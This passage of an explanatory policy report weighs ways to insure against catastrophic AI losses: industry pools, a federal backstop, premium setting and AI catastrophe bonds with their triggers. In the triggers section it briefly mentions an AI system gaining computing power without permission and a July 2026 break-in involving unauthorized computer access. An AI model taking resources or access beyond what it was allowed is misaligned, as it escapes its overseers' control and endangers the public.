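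How the industry divides the costs also affects each company's incentive to be careful. A US fund for oil spills gets most of its money from a fixed tax on each barrel, so careful and careless companies pay the same rate. Trout (2025) considers this the worst arrangement for moral hazard. A pool could instead charge each developer according to its safety record, but someone would have to measure that record, which raises the same problems as in cyber insurance. The shared liability that Friedman (2025) proposes would give the pool a legal basis, but a developer in a country that had not joined the scheme might still pay nothing.

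All three layers would normally pay only what a developer legally owed, so they would share the main gap in liability insurance. The law could solve this by letting victims claim from the fund directly. But the fund would then be closer to public disaster relief than to liability insurance, and its costs would be harder to predict.

### What should the government charge?

CSIS and Trout et al. both model their proposals on the Price-Anderson Act and describe the federal government as its top layer. But the government no longer owes anything under the Act, so an AI fund that copied it exactly would leave $30 billion of the smaller loss, or $980 billion of the larger one, for Congress to consider afterwards. The AI fund would need a much stronger federal promise than the nuclear scheme now has.

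Such a promise would be valuable even in years without a disaster. Suppose the $50 billion loss has a 1-in-100 chance each year and the $1 trillion loss a 1-in-1,000 chance. The government's expected cost is $1.28 billion a year, compared with $220 million for the insurers and the pool combined. If the government charged nothing, taxpayers would bear 85% of the expected loss. Once damage passed $20 billion, the industry would also have no financial reason to limit further damage.

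Trout and colleagues therefore want developers to give something in return for the backstop, such as premiums, better security or more disclosure. They contrast this with the terrorism program, which they call "a straight subsidy". They also suggest that governments share summary scores from classified tests of frontier models. A score for how much a model helps with biological weapons would give underwriters information that no private tester could obtain.

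Setting the premium would be very difficult. The government's expected cost would fall to about $400 million a year if the chance of the $1 trillion loss were 1 in 10,000, and rise to about $10 billion if it were 1 in 100. Developers would lobby for the lower estimate, and there would be no claims record to disprove it. The government could start with a high charge and refund part of it after years without a disaster, as nuclear insurers do.

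### Should Congress wait?

CSIS recommends that Congress prepare a backstop now but put it into effect later. Congress would first set up a database of AI incidents. Companies could report most incidents voluntarily and anonymously, as pilots report near misses to an American aviation safety system, but would have to report severe ones in health care and infrastructure. State and federal officials would also identify which losses existing insurance policies exclude. CSIS says Congress needs this data to decide how large the backstop should be, and that approving one without it would mean acting "in the dark".

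The law would also need a precise trigger. CSIS wants it to define the type of model failure, the total loss required and the official who certifies the event, and cites Merck's long dispute with its insurers over the war exclusion. A fund limited to "model failure" might not cover a weapons attack, because a model that helps a terrorist with chemistry may be working as its developer designed it.

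The argument for waiting is weaker for the size of the backstop. Thousands of reports about wrong answers and deleted files would help insurers price everyday cover but would reveal much less about a disaster that might happen once in 1,000 years. Scenario exercises like the U.S. Treasury's would be more useful for that, and officials could run one within a year.

CSIS also argues that if Abraham and Sharkey are right that fears about insurability are exaggerated, the backstop would never pay out and so would cost nothing. But even if it never paid out, developers might take more risks because they expected the government to cover the consequences. The public would then be in more danger, whether or not a disaster followed.

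Trout and colleagues think it is a mistake to wait for losses. They cite the disruption that followed when insurers withdrew terrorism cover after September 11, 2001. If Congress wrote a program in the weeks after an AI disaster, it would probably favor speed over good incentives. It could avoid this by passing the definitions and the method of charging developers now, and adding the amounts once it had better estimates.

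The two papers are linked to each other and to the businesses they would help. AIUC led the July report, which calls for a bigger AI insurance market. Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes government-licensed verifiers of AI systems, sponsored the CSIS paper, which recommends licensing such verifiers. One of the July report's co-authors is also from Fathom.

### How an AI catastrophe bond would work

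Catastrophe bonds could bring in money from outside both the insurance industry and the government. Insurers already use them to pass some of the risk of hurricanes and earthquakes to investors. *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (Reti and Weil, 2026), published in the online magazine AI Frontiers, proposes that AI developers use them too.

Suppose a developer arranges a three-year, $100 million bond and pays investors $12 million a year, a coupon of 12%. Investors hand over the $100 million, and a company set up for this purpose holds it in safe assets as collateral. If no disaster happens, investors get their $100 million back after three years and have earned $36 million in coupons. If a disaster meets the bond's conditions, some or all of the collateral goes toward the damages, and investors lose that money.

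Catastrophe bonds are funded before a disaster happens, so victims don't depend on an insurer being solvent. But the bonds are expensive, because each dollar of collateral can back only one bond. Trout and colleagues report that catastrophe bonds provide only about 0.5% of the cover in the cyber insurance market.

Reti and Weil also want the bonds to make developers safer. An independent index would score each developer's safety practices, and a worse score would mean a higher coupon. If the coupon ranged from 10% to 14%, the safest developer would pay $4 million a year less on a $100 million bond than the most dangerous one. The companies they have in mind already spend hundreds of millions a year on safety research and compliance, by their own account, so $4 million would be a small reward.

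The index would need the same inspections and tests as an insurance policy. Reti and Weil present the bonds as a way for developers to buy protection "without engaging the insurance industry", but Trout and colleagues argue that bonds can't replace the work of underwriters. Investors know much less about a model than its developer does, and someone has to estimate the risk before the bond goes on sale. According to his profile on AI Frontiers, Reti runs a start-up that measures AI risk, so he could benefit from demand for such estimates.

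### How much cover could $50 million buy?

Reti and Weil suppose that five developers each pay about $10 million a year. To work out how much cover this $50 million would buy, they estimate the coupon that investors would demand. They assume an expected loss of 2% of investors' money a year, and multiply it by a "risk multiple" of 4 to 6 to reward investors for taking an uncertain risk. They then add the 2% expected loss, which gives a coupon of 10% to 14%. Dividing $50 million by these rates gives cover of $357 million to $500 million.

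The catastrophe bond market normally defines the multiple differently, as the coupon, excluding any interest on the collateral, divided by the expected loss. By that definition, a coupon of 10% to 14% on an expected loss of 2% is a multiple of 5 to 7, not 4 to 6. Reti and Weil report that past bonds had multiples of roughly 2 to 5, so their estimate runs from the top of the historical range to well above it.

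| Assumption, with a 2% expected loss | Coupon | Cover for $50 million a year |
|---|---|---|
| Reti and Weil's formula | 10% to 14% | $357 million to $500 million |
| A multiple of 4 to 6, on the standard definition | 8% to 12% | $417 million to $625 million |
| The historical range, a multiple of 2 to 5 | 4% to 10% | $500 million to $1.25 billion |

The 2% expected loss is a guess, and it matters more than the choice of formula. At a standard multiple of 5, an expected loss of 1% would mean a coupon of 5% and cover of $1 billion, while an expected loss of 5% would mean a coupon of 25% and cover of only $200 million.

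On any of these assumptions, the bonds would be small compared with the losses from a disaster. Cover of $500 million would pay 1% of a $50 billion loss, and all five developers would have to share it. Reti and Weil think the market could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years, especially if governments made the bonds compulsory. At their coupon rates, a market of that size would cost the industry $300 million to $700 million a year. The bonds could provide part of the industry's layer in a larger fund, but could not replace the government's layer.

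### When AI shares fall too

Investors like ordinary catastrophe bonds partly because a hurricane rarely has much effect on the stock market. But a disaster large enough to trigger an AI bond would probably also cause AI shares to fall. According to Trout and colleagues, the largest AI-related companies have produced about three-quarters of the S&P 500's return since ChatGPT's launch. Many of the pension funds and other institutions that might buy the bonds would therefore already have a lot of money in AI.

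A fund with $95 million in shares and $5 million in AI catastrophe bonds would lose $24 million at once if a disaster wiped out the bonds and cut the value of the shares by 20%. If a hurricane wiped out $5 million in hurricane bonds instead, the shares would probably do no worse than usual that year. Investors would therefore want a higher coupon for the AI risk, so a given premium would buy less cover.

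Reti and Weil reply that investors could protect themselves by betting against technology shares. This can work, but it may cost more than the bond earns. An investor with a $10 million bond might bet $20 million that AI shares will fall. If a disaster halved their price, the bet would gain $10 million, enough to replace the lost bond. But if the shares rose 20% in a year without a disaster, the bet would lose $4 million, more than three times the $1.2 million that a 12% coupon would pay.

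The link with share prices also makes the bonds a poor measure of danger. Reti and Weil argue that a lack of buyers at a plausible price would suggest that developers or regulators had underestimated the risk. But investors might also stay away because they already owned too many AI shares or did not understand the conditions for a payout.

### What should release the money?

Reti and Weil compare several possible triggers for the bond. It could pay when a court awards damages, so that the money goes to a proven liability, but victims might wait years. It could instead pay when total losses from AI across the industry pass a set amount. That would avoid arguments over which developer was responsible, but investors in a careful company's bond would pay for a careless company's disaster. The bond could also pay after a directly measurable event, such as an AI system gaining access to more than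 a certain amount of computing power without permission.

A measured event is the fastest trigger, but it may not match the harm. The July 2026 break-in might have met a test based on unauthorized computer access, although the damage was modest. An epidemic that began with a chatbot's advice would not meet it, even if millions of people died. *AI Risk Bonds*, a 2026 conference paper, proposes a similar plan that would release money after events such as "sustained hallucinations", meaning repeated false statements by a model. Such events may be so common that investors would demand coupons close to the full value of the bond.

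The World Bank's pandemic bonds show what can go wrong with a measured trigger. The bank sold $320 million of them in 2017 to get money quickly to poorer countries during an outbreak. The conditions for a payout included a minimum number of deaths, spread to more than one country, continued growth in cases and a wait of at least 12 weeks. An Ebola outbreak that began in the Democratic Republic of Congo in 2018 killed more than 2,000 people without releasing any of the investors' money, because too few people died in a second country.

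COVID-19 did not meet the conditions for a payout until the spring of 2020, when the disease had already spread around the world. The bonds and related contracts then released about $196 million for 64 countries, an average of about $3 million each. The money was already available in January, when it could have done more good.

The strict conditions protected investors from paying for minor outbreaks, which kept the coupons down. An AI bond would face the same trade-off, and it would also be hard to show that AI had caused the harm. Reti and Weil suggest moving the collateral into a separate account as soon as a measured failure occurs, and paying it out once a court confirms who is liable. This would keep the money safe for victims but would not get it to them any sooner. A bond could release a tenth of the collateral immediately for emergency costs and hold the rest for the court. Investors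 would then demand higher coupons to cover the risk of losing that tenth to a false alarm.
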